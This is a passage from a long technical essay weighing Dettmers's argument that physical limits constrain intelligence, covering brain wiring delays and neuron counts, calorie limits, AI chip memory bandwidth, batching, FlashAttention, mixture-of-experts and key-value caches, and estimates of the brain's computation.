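Wen and Chklovskii began with a network in which each of n neurons can form a synapse with any other. The number of possible synapses grows as n², and each takes up space, so the network's volume also grows as n². Its width grows as the cube root of the volume, or n^(2/3). Thicker axons carry signals faster but also push the neurons apart, so the delay is shortest at an intermediate thickness, about the size of a synapse. At that thickness the delay is proportional to the network's width, so it also grows as n^(2/3). They took one millisecond, about the length of a nerve pulse, as the longest tolerable delay, which limits the network to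 about 10,000 neurons. That is roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cylinder of closely connected cortex.

They then considered a brain in which most neurons send only one long axon to another region. A myelinated axon carries signals at a speed proportional to its thickness, but thickening all the long axons widens the brain in the same proportion. Thicker axons therefore don't shorten the delay, which grows as the square root of the number of neurons. The delay in a flat computer memory also grows as the square root of its capacity, but for a different reason.

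| Network | Neurons | Delay if every neuron can connect to every other | Delay with one long axon per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical column | 10,000 | about 1 millisecond | not applicable |
| Mouse cortex | 10 million | 50 milliseconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Human cortex | 10 billion | several seconds | 20 milliseconds |

The figures are reliable only to within a factor of about ten, but the gap in the last row is much larger. A human cortex with sparse long connections can work at the speed people do, but one with unrestricted connections would be too slow to catch a ball.

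The same calculation explains why white matter is separate from grey matter. Thick axons running through the local circuits would push neighbouring neurons apart and slow the signals between them. Thickening the local axons could not make up for this delay, because the speed of an axon without myelin rises only with the square root of its thickness.

AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that about 850,000 kilometres of fibres connect the brain's 86 billion neurons. About 80 per cent of that length is local connections averaging 0.68 millimetres. The rest is myelinated fibres that probably average several centimetres.

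Only a few of the long fibres are fast. Hari and Parkkonen explain that a large brain whose axons were all thick would be too big for birth. Instead, a small share of very thick fibres keeps the shortest crossing time between the hemispheres below 5 milliseconds in all mammals, whatever their brain size. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons are about as thick in large brains as in small ones. The thickest it found measured 9 thousandths of a millimetre in a human and 6.5 in a monkey. Hari and Parkkonen compare this to a chip, which has many thin, slow wires for local connections and a few thick, fast ones for long distances.

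The brain's slow signals also matter less because its neurons work in parallel. While one signal crosses between the hemispheres, billions of neurons can exchange signals with their neighbours.

Ringo and colleagues suggested that delay might even explain why the hemispheres specialise, with speech, for example, depending mainly on the left one. A process that needs several rounds of communication would be too slow if each round crossed the brain, so it would work better with all its neurons on one side. They predicted strong specialisation in elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than ours.

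The evidence for this conjecture is mixed. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues, in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found that larger brains had relatively more connections within each hemisphere and fewer between them, in both men and women. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested the idea on behaviour, using paw, hand or foot preferences in 28 species. If the conjecture were right, species with larger brains should have had fewer individuals without a preference, but they did not. They had more right-sided individuals and fewer left-sided ones, and only two of the study's six predictions held.

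That test was indirect, since a preferred paw is only one sign of specialisation, and it included no elephants or whales. There is much stronger evidence for sparse long-range wiring than for Ringo's explanation of why the left and right hemispheres specialise.

### Elephants and whales

A Hacker News commenter who defended Dettmers's essay pointed out that elephants and whales are not cleverer than people despite having larger brains, so intelligence does not depend only on the amount of brain. The commenter also said that the distance from the centre of their head to Broca's region, an area involved in speech, had no effect on how well they spoke, whereas distance is critical in a computer's caches.

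Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, but the delay grows more slowly than the brain's weight. An elephant's brain weighs nearly 5 kilograms and a human's about 1.4, so the elephant's is only about 1.5 times as wide. A signal that takes 25 milliseconds to cross a human brain along an average fibre would take just under 40 to cross an elephant's, and around 45 to cross a sperm whale's, which weighs about 8 kilograms. Delays of this size might make an animal think more slowly, or make some tasks that need many crossings impractical, but they hardly seem enough to explain the whole difference between an elephant and a person.

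The number of neurons in each region explains more. In 2014, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues published neuron counts for an African elephant, which they obtained by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighed twice as much as a human one but contained only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in humans.

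The elephant therefore has a large cortex with few neurons. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* shows how much the density of neurons can vary between groups of mammals. In rodents, cortical volume grows as the number of neurons to the power of 1.65, whereas in primates the exponent is 0.97. A rodent cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 45 times as large, while a primate cortex is only about nine times as large. Primates can so have many neurons close together, much as denser memory cells put more data within reach of a processor.

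Neuron density explains the elephant's case but not the pilot whale's. Werbos and Wack cite a count of about 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale's neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. That is more than twice the human number. If the number of cortical neurons determined intelligence, pilot whales would be more intelligent than humans.

There are several possible reasons why whales don't appear to be more intelligent than people. Whale cortex lacks one of the six layers found in land mammals, the one that receives most sensory input, so its neurons may do different work. Whales also have no hands and can't write anything down for the next generation. It is unclear how to test them fairly. Werbos and Wack observe that people devised the tests on which people score highest, and that nobody has recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour.

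The animal comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that distance sets an upper limit on intelligence. It does show that adding brain tissue is not enough to raise intelligence, and that how the tissue is arranged matters.

### Calories and pregnancy

Dettmers concludes from his argument about food, cooking and pregnancy that human intelligence has already reached a physical limit. He writes that one can calculate a primate's number of neurons from its average calorie intake "within 99% accuracy". He attributes the human limit to pregnancy, when a woman's gut has to supply two brains, and rejects the older explanation that the width of the birth canal limits brain size.

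The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but accounts for 20 per cent of its energy use, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Research on diet supports part of Dettmers's account. In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that a primate living on raw food could not eat for enough hours a day to support both a very large body and a very large number of neurons. They proposed that cooking freed human ancestors from this trade-off.

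The number of neurons an animal has depends on how much energy its body uses, as well as how many calories it eats. A gorilla eats more than a person but has less than half as many neurons, because more of its food goes to maintaining its body. Elephants eat more than 100 kilograms of plants a day and still have fewer cortical neurons than humans.

The claim about pregnancy also has some scientific support. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that a mother's metabolism determines when a human baby is born. Towards the end of pregnancy, she uses energy at close to twice her resting rate, which is near the most that people can sustain for months. They proposed that birth comes when the foetus is about to need more energy than she can supply. Their argument is consistent with Dettmers's view that the birth canal is not the main constraint.

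However, a limit on the length of pregnancy does not limit the size of the adult brain. A newborn's brain is only about a third of its adult size, so most of its growth happens after birth. Quanta Magazine reports that the brain uses nearly 50 per cent of an infant's energy, and Jamadar (2025) that it takes up to half of a child's basic energy needs at the peak of early development. The brain's demand for energy relative to the body is therefore highest after birth. Breastfeeding mothers still supply much of that energy, but anyone can feed the child after weaning. In a species with larger adult brains, babies could be born at the same stage and grow for longer.

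Direct counterexamples also show that the average human brain size cannot be a point beyond which reproduction fails. A woman pregnant with twins supplies energy to two fetal brains as well as her own. Twins are usually born earlier and smaller, as one would expect if mothers can supply only so much energy, but their two brains together weigh far more than one slightly enlarged brain would. Neanderthals reproduced with brains that were larger on average than those of modern humans, and brain size varies widely among healthy people today.

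An adult with a slightly larger brain would need little extra food. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 410 kilocalories a day. A brain 10 per cent larger, with the same energy use per gram, would need another 41, or about half a slice of bread. This might have mattered to people who often went hungry, and evolution may well have stopped enlarging the brain when the benefit of extra neurons no longer outweighed the need for more food. If so, the brain's present size is a compromise under past conditions rather than a physical limit.

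The brain is also far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Levy and Calvert note that, by the simplest physical measure, a neuron uses about a hundred million times the theoretical minimum energy per bit.

Even if Dettmers were right about pregnancy, the limit would not apply to a data centre. A gut can absorb only so much food in a day, and a foetus gets its energy only through its mother. A computer draws power from a grid, and its owners can add a second building when the first is full. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares a brain's 12 watts, a lower estimate than the usual 20, with the 21 million watts of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer. Frontier thus used nearly two million times as much power as a brain.

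Data centres do have their own energy limits, set by electricity prices, grid connections and cooling. The same paper argues that a superintelligence on present-day semiconductor technology would need more energy than civilisation can supply, although it does not rule out such a machine in principle. That argument depends on how much computation the machine needs and how efficient the chips are, neither of which is affected by the diet of primates.

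### Memory and computation in the same place

A defender of Dettmers can accept all of this and still deny that the brain is evidence about conventional computers, because the two have different architectures. The strength of a synapse works like a weight in a neural network. It stores something the brain has learned and also determines how strongly an incoming signal affects the next neuron. The brain therefore never has to fetch its weights from elsewhere, whereas a conventional computer does. On this view, the brain proves only that general intelligence is possible for systems that merge memory and computation.

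Researchers who build other kinds of hardware often make this point. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025), an overview of machines modelled on the brain, suggests that the difference in construction may limit standard computers' ability to reach human-like intelligence. *AHaH Computing* (2014) illustrates the problem with an IBM simulation of a network about the size of a cat's cortex, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on 147,456 processors and drew 2.9 million watts. Scaled up to a human cortex running in real time, it would have needed over 7 billion watts, the output of several large power stations.

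The objection succeeds against the existence proof. Conventional computers separate memory from processing and the brain does not, so an argument against AGI on conventional hardware can rely on that separation without also ruling out general intelligence in the brain. Inferring from the brain that GPUs can be generally intelligent therefore requires another argument.

The IBM figure does not show that separate memory makes AGI impossible, because it measures the resources needed with the processors and software of its time. By a rough calculation, newer hardware could read the strengths of all the synapses in a human brain more than 40 times a second. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, their strengths would fill the memories of about 560 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and each chip can read its whole memory in 22.5 milliseconds. By Dally's figures for main memory,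 reading all the strengths once a second would take about 16,000 watts, which is 800 times the brain's entire power supply but a small amount for a data centre.

This calculation covers only fetching the weights, not the traffic between chips, and one byte may be too little to describe what a synapse does. But the overhead of keeping memory separate from the processor is finite, and the objection doesn't show that it is prohibitive.

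Merging memory and computation removes the need to fetch weights, but neurons still have to send their results to other neurons, which uses most of the signalling energy by Levy and Calvert's count. Another Hacker News commenter agreed that the brain keeps memory and computation together, but added that computers communicate faster between distant parts.

The brain's arrangement also has disadvantages. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026), a theoretical paper on consciousness, describes in-memory computing as close to ideal for controlling movement in real time. But the meaning of a pattern of activity depends on the particular neurons and connections of one brain, so a copy would make no sense in another. The paper argues that the arrangement is therefore unsuitable for content that has to last for days, move flexibly around the brain or pass between people through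 language. Much of what people mean by general intelligence depends on such content. A conventional computer stores its weights apart from the circuits that use them, so it can copy them exactly and send them anywhere.

The difference between the two architectures is also partly a matter of degree. *Neuromorphic engineering* describes designs that interleave memory with arithmetic units or put the two closer together, which shortens the wires and saves energy. Conventional machines already do some of this with caches and HBM.

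The brain's example would extend to conventional hardware if a conventional machine could do the brain's work fast enough. Such a machine can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If the brain's work is computation, the remaining questions are how much computation the brain does, how much data it moves, and whether a machine can keep up at an affordable cost. Estimates of the brain's arithmetic alone would not answer these questions. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore proposes comparing brains and computers by how many connections they can send signals across per second.

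Brain simulations run into the same problem. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) projects that simulating the whole human brain would need a large cluster of GPUs, with memory and the links between chips as possible bottlenecks. According to the report, peak arithmetic rates have grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Programmers can reduce data traffic by copying the brain's layout. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a simulation of 15 billion neurons on 1,000 GPUs, the software divided the neurons among the chips to balance the computation and limit communication. However, each simulated neuron had only 100 incoming synapses, while real neurons have thousands.

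The other way to close the gap is to find a form of intelligence that suits conventional hardware better than the brain's does. The brain proves that one design works, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system must work the same way. For example, a computer can fetch data from its separate memory once and use it to process hundreds of inputs in a batch, which spreads the time and energy of the fetch over all of them. A brain serves only one body, so it can't share its synapses among many people in this way.

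## How neural networks reduce memory traffic

How much a shared fetch helps depends on the chip's peak arithmetic rate, its memory bandwidth, and the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte moved.

### The roofline rule

The roofline rule gives a program's highest possible speed:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

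On a graph, speed rises in a straight line as intensity increases, then levels off at the peak rate, like the outline of a roof. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) presents a tool that uses the rule to estimate an AI system's performance without access to the hardware. Reddi says the tightest limit "binds", because loosening any other does not improve performance.

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each, on memory that delivers 8 terabytes per second, as the B200's does, takes 0.125 seconds to read its weights once. With one user, the chip performs two operations for each byte it reads, so it can reach at most 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.36 per cent of the B200's peak of 4,500 trillion. The user receives at most eight tokens a second, where tokens are the word-sized pieces into which the model splits text.

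With 500 users in a batch, the intensity is 1,000 operations per byte. The memory could then supply data fast enough for 8,000 trillion operations per second, more than the chip can perform, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each step takes 0.22 seconds instead of 0.125, but it produces 500 tokens, so total output rises from 8 tokens a second to 2,250.

The two limits meet at an intensity of about 560, which requires a batch of about 280. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the B200's peak on 16-bit numbers as 2,250 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the required intensity is halved, but each weight takes up two bytes instead of one, so the batch still has to be about 280.

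A trillion weights would not fit in one B200's 180 GB, but six chips could hold them and read them in 21 milliseconds, since each chip reads only its own share. The extra chips add arithmetic capacity and bandwidth in the same proportion, so the batch size needed to keep the arithmetic units busy stays the same.

### Batching

Batching requires inputs that the chip can process at the same time. In training, the text already exists, so the model can work on thousands of tokens at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* divides inference, the use of a finished model, into two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model reads the user's whole input in parallel, so a question of a thousand tokens is a batch of a thousand. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

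*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) concludes that arithmetic often limits prefill, while memory limits decoding. A company can fill the batch during decoding by serving many users together, but each user waits longer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek accepted slow responses so that it could run very large batches and use as little computing power as possible to serve users.

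Large batches also need many users. If each user has the model generating text for ten minutes a day, keeping a batch of 280 full around the clock takes about 40,000 users. Dettmers similarly argues that large models are cheap to run only with a large user base. But he too sees unused performance in current hardware, because he thinks better software could let a model with about 300 billion weights run at small scale as efficiently as the leading companies run theirs.

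A model can also reuse its weights within a single conversation. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead. The main model checks the prediction in parallel with its other work, so one reading of the weights can yield two tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 to 90 per cent of these predictions are correct and that the model therefore generates text 1.8 times as fast.

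### Tiling

Tiling means cutting a large calculation into blocks that fit in on-chip memory and doing as much work as possible on each block before fetching the next. Suppose a chip multiplies two large matrices of one-byte numbers in square blocks b numbers wide. Multiplying one pair of blocks takes 2b³ operations and loads 2b² bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is b operations per byte. The blocks therefore have to be 560 numbers wide to reach the B200's 560 operations per byte. Each block then takes up about 0.3 megabytes, which fits easily on the chip.

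This calculation supports Dettmers's remark that a chip with 10 exaFLOP/s would be useless without more memory to supply it. With 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, such a chip would need an intensity of 1.25 million operations per byte. That would require blocks 1.25 million numbers wide, and each block would fill 1.6 terabytes, thousands of times as much as a chip can hold.

Attention is harder to tile than ordinary matrix multiplication. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of other tokens, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the values. A text of 32,768 tokens produces a table of about a billion scores. The standard method writes this table to main memory and reads it back.

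*FlashAttention* (2022), by Tri Dao and colleagues, avoids storing the table. The chip loads a block of queries, keys and values, computes their scores, and immediately uses them to update the weighted average. Each share depends on the total for its whole row, which is not available until the chip has processed the last block. The chip therefore keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales its earlier results when these change. It writes only the finished average back to main memory.

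For N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, the standard method accesses main memory a number of times proportional to Nd + N². For FlashAttention, the number is proportional to N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. If d is 128 and M is 100,000, d²/M is about 0.16, so FlashAttention needs roughly a sixth of the traffic for a long text, apart from constant factors. In training, it does more arithmetic than the standard method because it recalculates scores instead of storing them. It still runs much faster, which is direct evidence that memory traffic had been the bottleneck.

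*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that even with tiling, both memory traffic and arithmetic grow with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long therefore needs a hundred times as much of each.

On recent chips, main memory is no longer the biggest obstacle for this operation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the fourth version of FlashAttention is limited by the calculation of exponentials, which convert scores into shares, and by traffic within the chip. There may be little left to gain from tuning it. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) increased its speed on a B200 by an average of 7.3 per cent across 24 test cases.

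### Sparse expert layers

In a dense model, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model splits its MLP layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. Each of its expert layers sends a token to eight of 256 experts, plus one more that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense model Llama-3.1 405B.

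Sparse layers also reduce memory traffic for a single user, because the chip reads only the experts it needs. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 can produce nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that has one consumer GPU and costs about $10,000.

Sparse layers make weights harder to reuse when a model serves many users. Different tokens use different experts, so a large batch requires nearly all the weights, but each expert processes only one token in 32 on average. The batch must contain about 9,000 tokens to give every expert the 280 inputs that a B200 needs. Ma and Patterson therefore think mixture-of-experts models help in training but add to the burden on memory and communication in inference.

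The experts are usually on different chips, and the links between those chips have limited bandwidth too. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, under ideal conditions, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user with links carrying 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 with links carrying 900. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, extends the roofline rule to these links in systems that run attention and experts on separate chips. It finds that adding chips for the experts can fail to improve utilisation because the network can't deliver tokens fast enough.

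### The key-value cache

Batching fails most clearly for the key-value cache. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a conversation to avoid recomputing them, and reads them again for each new token. Users in a batch can share one read of the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which must be read separately except for any opening text that several conversations share.

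The caches for a batch of conversations can take up much more memory than the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues report that the cache in Llama-3.1 405B takes 516 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 52 gigabytes. A batch of 280 such conversations would need 14.5 terabytes, the memory of about 80 B200s, while the weights would take up only 0.4 terabytes at one byte each. Batching lets all 280 conversations share each read of the weights, but it doesn't reduce the memory traffic from reading each conversation's cache.

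An attention layer makes many comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. In the original transformer, each head has its own keys and values, so each cached number is used in only one multiplication and one addition per new token. At two bytes per number, the arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte. A B200 needs about 280 operations per byte to reach its full computing speed with 16-bit numbers.

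Newer designs let heads share the cache. Llama-3.1 405B has 128 heads, and groups of 16 use the same keys and values, which raises the intensity to about 16. DeepSeek-V3 instead compresses the keys and values for all its heads into one short list of numbers per layer. This reduces the cache to 70 kilobytes per token, less than a seventh of Llama's.

The compression also greatly increases reuse. With the dimensions in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, each layer stores 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes, per token. If the heads work directly on this compressed list, they perform about 279,000 operations on it for each new token. That is about 240 operations per byte, close to what the B200 needs. The heads of one model can therefore share cached data in a way that batching can't provide between users, though the cache still grows with the conversation.

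The model can further reduce cache traffic by storing the cache with fewer bits, keeping only the most recent tokens, or reading only a small share of earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues warn that keeping only recent tokens weakens reasoning over long texts. Reading selected tokens saves traffic only to the extent that the model can find the important ones without reading everything.

### Memory closer to the arithmetic

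Engineers can also improve the memory itself. Ma and Patterson report that the bandwidth of one HBM stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, and its maximum capacity from 4 to 64 gibibytes. They list eight stacks for Nvidia's Rubin generation. Eight of the newest stacks would deliver about 16 terabytes per second, enough to read a trillion one-byte weights in about 0.06 seconds, half the B200's time.

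Trends in GPU performance and memory prices support Dettmers's premise that memory is becoming more expensive relative to arithmetic. Between 2012 and 2022, the rate at which Nvidia's GPUs process 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, so programs had to do almost five times as much arithmetic per byte moved to or from memory to keep the chips busy. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a gigabyte per second of its bandwidth each cost 35 per cent more in 2025 than in 2023, whereas ordinary memory became cheaper between 2022 and 2025.

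High-bandwidth flash is a proposed alternative that stacks the flash memory used in phones and solid-state drives. The table gives Ma and Patterson's approximate figures.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Delay | Smallest read | Write endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 32 bytes | high |
| One high-bandwidth flash stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | thousands of nanoseconds | 4,096 bytes | low |
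| One DDR5 module (ordinary memory) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 64 bytes | high |

Flash would suit the weights of a finished model, which don't change and which the chip reads in a predictable order. It suits the key-value cache poorly, because the model writes to that cache with every token and repeated writes wear flash out. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that use flash for both and found that it allows larger batches and fewer GPUs, but only if it reads about as fast as HBM and lasts much longer than it does now.

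Another approach places arithmetic units inside the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But the logic is slower, the chip stores less data, and programmers have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the logic on a separate chip next to the memory or stacked with it. That gives 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Stacks are hard to cool, but decoding needs so little arithmetic per byte that the logic could run slowly and produce less heat.

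A wafer-scale chip avoids external memory by covering a whole silicon wafer with arithmetic units and fast on-chip memory. The third-generation chip from the American company Cerebras has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a total bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times the B200's. Holding a trillion one-byte weights would take 23 of these chips, not counting key-value caches. Cerebras and another company, Groq, both tried to do without external memory, but Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew their on-chip memory and both companies had to add external memory later.

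### Fu's argument about utilisation

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers in December 2025 with the essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads work on kernels, the programs that run on a GPU, at the cloud company Together AI, and previously worked on FlashAttention. According to Together AI's summary of his figures in *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often reach only about 20 per cent of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate, and inference often reaches less than 10 per cent. Fu concludes that better software, designed together with the hardware, could raise performance by an order of magnitude.

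Baobao Algorithm Notes put DeepSeek-V3's training utilisation at 36 to 37 per cent, with an upper estimate of 39. The difference from Fu's figure comes mostly from the peak speed used as the denominator. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, so each GPU performed about 386 trillion operations per second. That is 39 per cent of the chip's peak of 989.5 trillion on 16-bit numbers, but only about 20 per cent of its peak on 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high.

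| Operations counted per token | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 250 billion (Zhao and colleagues) | 39 per cent | 19.5 per cent |
| 222 billion (six for each active weight) | 35 per cent | 17 per cent |

Much of DeepSeek-V3's training arithmetic ran in 8 bits, so Fu's 20 per cent is a fair figure for how much of the chip's full capability the training used. But some of the work ran in 16 bits, where the chip's peak rate is half as high, so even perfect software could not have reached 100 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Measuring the same run against the 16-bit peak would double its apparent efficiency.

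During inference, utilisation can be low even with perfect software, as the roofline rule shows. If a B200 serves a batch of 14 users and reads its weights at full bandwidth, its arithmetic units run at 5 per cent of their peak. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* therefore recommends measuring how much of the memory bandwidth a system uses during decoding. If the memory is busy while the arithmetic units are idle, Dettmers's explanation is right. If both are idle, the cause is software, communication or a lack of work, which must be the case for Fu's argument to hold. We can't tell which case applies from Fu's percentages alone.

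There is good evidence that software often keeps chips from running faster. SemiAnalysis recorded that one system running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X increased its output per chip 110-fold within 26 days, on unchanged hardware. A gain that large mainly reflects a poor start on a newly released model, and engineers can't repeat it every month. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4’s MFU Drops* describes a smaller improvement to a more mature system, in which a program that overlaps communication with arithmetic ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as the previous method.

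Training offers evidence for both explanations. It can process many inputs together, so reading weights should not be the main problem. But Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic. Moving data reduced DeepSeek's computing performance, though the researchers think dedicated communication hardware could recover some of it.

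Better use of the same chips can make a training run at 20 per cent utilisation at most five times as fast. Larger gains require changes to the model or the hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that designing the model, software and chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take nearly seven doublings, not all of which would show up as higher utilisation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama-3.1 405B, so it would be cheaper to train even at half the utilisation.

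Fu's argument weakens Dettmers's forecast that progress will soon stall, because a fivefold gain could support several more years of work or one much larger model. It doesn't refute the claim that limits exist, since engineers can make this gain only once. Low utilisation also doesn't help to show that AGI is impossible, because a chip running at 5 per cent of its peak still completes the calculation, though each operation costs twenty times as much as on a fully used chip.

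### Is the transformer close to optimal?

*FlashAttention* partly supports Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to physically optimal. It proves that no exact attention algorithm can improve on the growth rate of main-memory traffic in the paper's algorithm across all sizes of on-chip memory. But the proof covers only exact attention, and a different way of combining information from distant tokens could need less traffic.

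Changes to attention have already produced large gains. Compared with Llama-3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3's compression shrank the cache and raised the number of operations per byte about 15-fold. Dettmers could answer that the result is still a transformer, with one kind of layer for local work and another for pooling distant information. But if "transformer" covers every such design, calling it near-optimal puts little limit on how far its energy use and memory traffic can fall. He gives no minimum energy or memory traffic per token to compare present models with.

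Some newer designs, including state-space models such as Mamba-2 and models with linear attention, replace the growing key-value cache with a memory of fixed size. They summarise everything they have read in this memory and update it with each token. If a conversation becomes ten times as long, the total traffic for this memory grows tenfold, whereas the traffic for an ordinary key-value cache grows a hundredfold. Dettmers argues that these designs can offer little more than attention because they address the same problem, but two designs can address the same problem with different amounts of memory traffic.

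A model with a fixed-size memory can't keep every detail of an arbitrarily long text, so it has to discard some before the user asks a question. Developers therefore often combine layers that use a fixed memory with layers that keep a full cache. If a quarter of the layers keep a full cache, the cache grows a quarter as fast, and the model can still look up exact details.

Such hybrids are already in use. Jianyu Huang, who writes a technical blog on AI systems, described Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 as a hybrid of Mamba and attention, and DeepSeek-V4 in April as a model with hybrid attention. Dettmers and Fu debated their essays on the MAD Podcast in January 2026 and discussed designs other than the classic transformer, including state-space models in working systems.

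Exact recall requires a physical minimum of memory. A model that may have to repeat any part of an arbitrary text must store as much information as the text contains, so its memory must grow in proportion to the text's length. But storing a token itself takes only two or three bytes, while DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache uses 70,000 bytes per token. Much of the extra memory keeps the text in a form the model can use immediately, and nobody has shown how much of it is necessary.

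## Whether a conventional machine can match the brain's computing

Dettmers's 2025 essay gives no figure for the computation that general intelligence needs, but he published one for the human brain ten years earlier. Other researchers have estimated the brain's computation since the 1980s, because the brain is the one undisputed example of general intelligence. Their estimates range from about 10^13 FLOP/s, or ten trillion operations per second, to more than 10^21, a hundred million times as many. One of Nvidia's B200 chips has a peak rate of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so matching the brain would take a small fraction of one chip by the lowest estimates and hundreds of thousands of chips by the highest.

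Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations a computer would need to do something the brain does, because neurons don't perform any that could be counted. They disagree mainly about what the computer would have to do.

### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the retina as a yardstick for the brain's computing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina is nervous tissue that detects edges and motion in an image before passing the results to the rest of the brain, and engineers could already build machines to do this job. Moravec gave the same steps in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

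1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports differences in brightness over one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
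3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The second step rests on programs that people had written and run. The third relies on a guess that all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead, which gave 10^13, a tenth of the estimate by volume.

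In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith gives little weight to estimates that scale up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also doubts that researchers know how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce everything a retina does. Some neural networks trained to predict the signals of single retinal cells use at least ten million operations per second per cell. For a million cells, that is at least 10^13 operations per second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up by volume would then give at least 10^18 operations per second for the brain.

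But models that need much less computation predict the responses of retinal cells nearly as well. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk in which the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a model that takes a weighted sum of the light and applies one simple curve to the result. Its predictions for a film of natural scenes had a correlation of 80 per cent with a cell's real responses. A cell's responses to two showings of the same film had a correlation of only 85 to 90 per cent with each other, so the model had little room to do better.

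### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith puts more trust in a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. Thousands of chemical processes go on at once inside a neuron, but they affect the rest of the brain only if they change the signals the neuron sends. He therefore tries to reproduce the signals and ignores the chemistry behind them.

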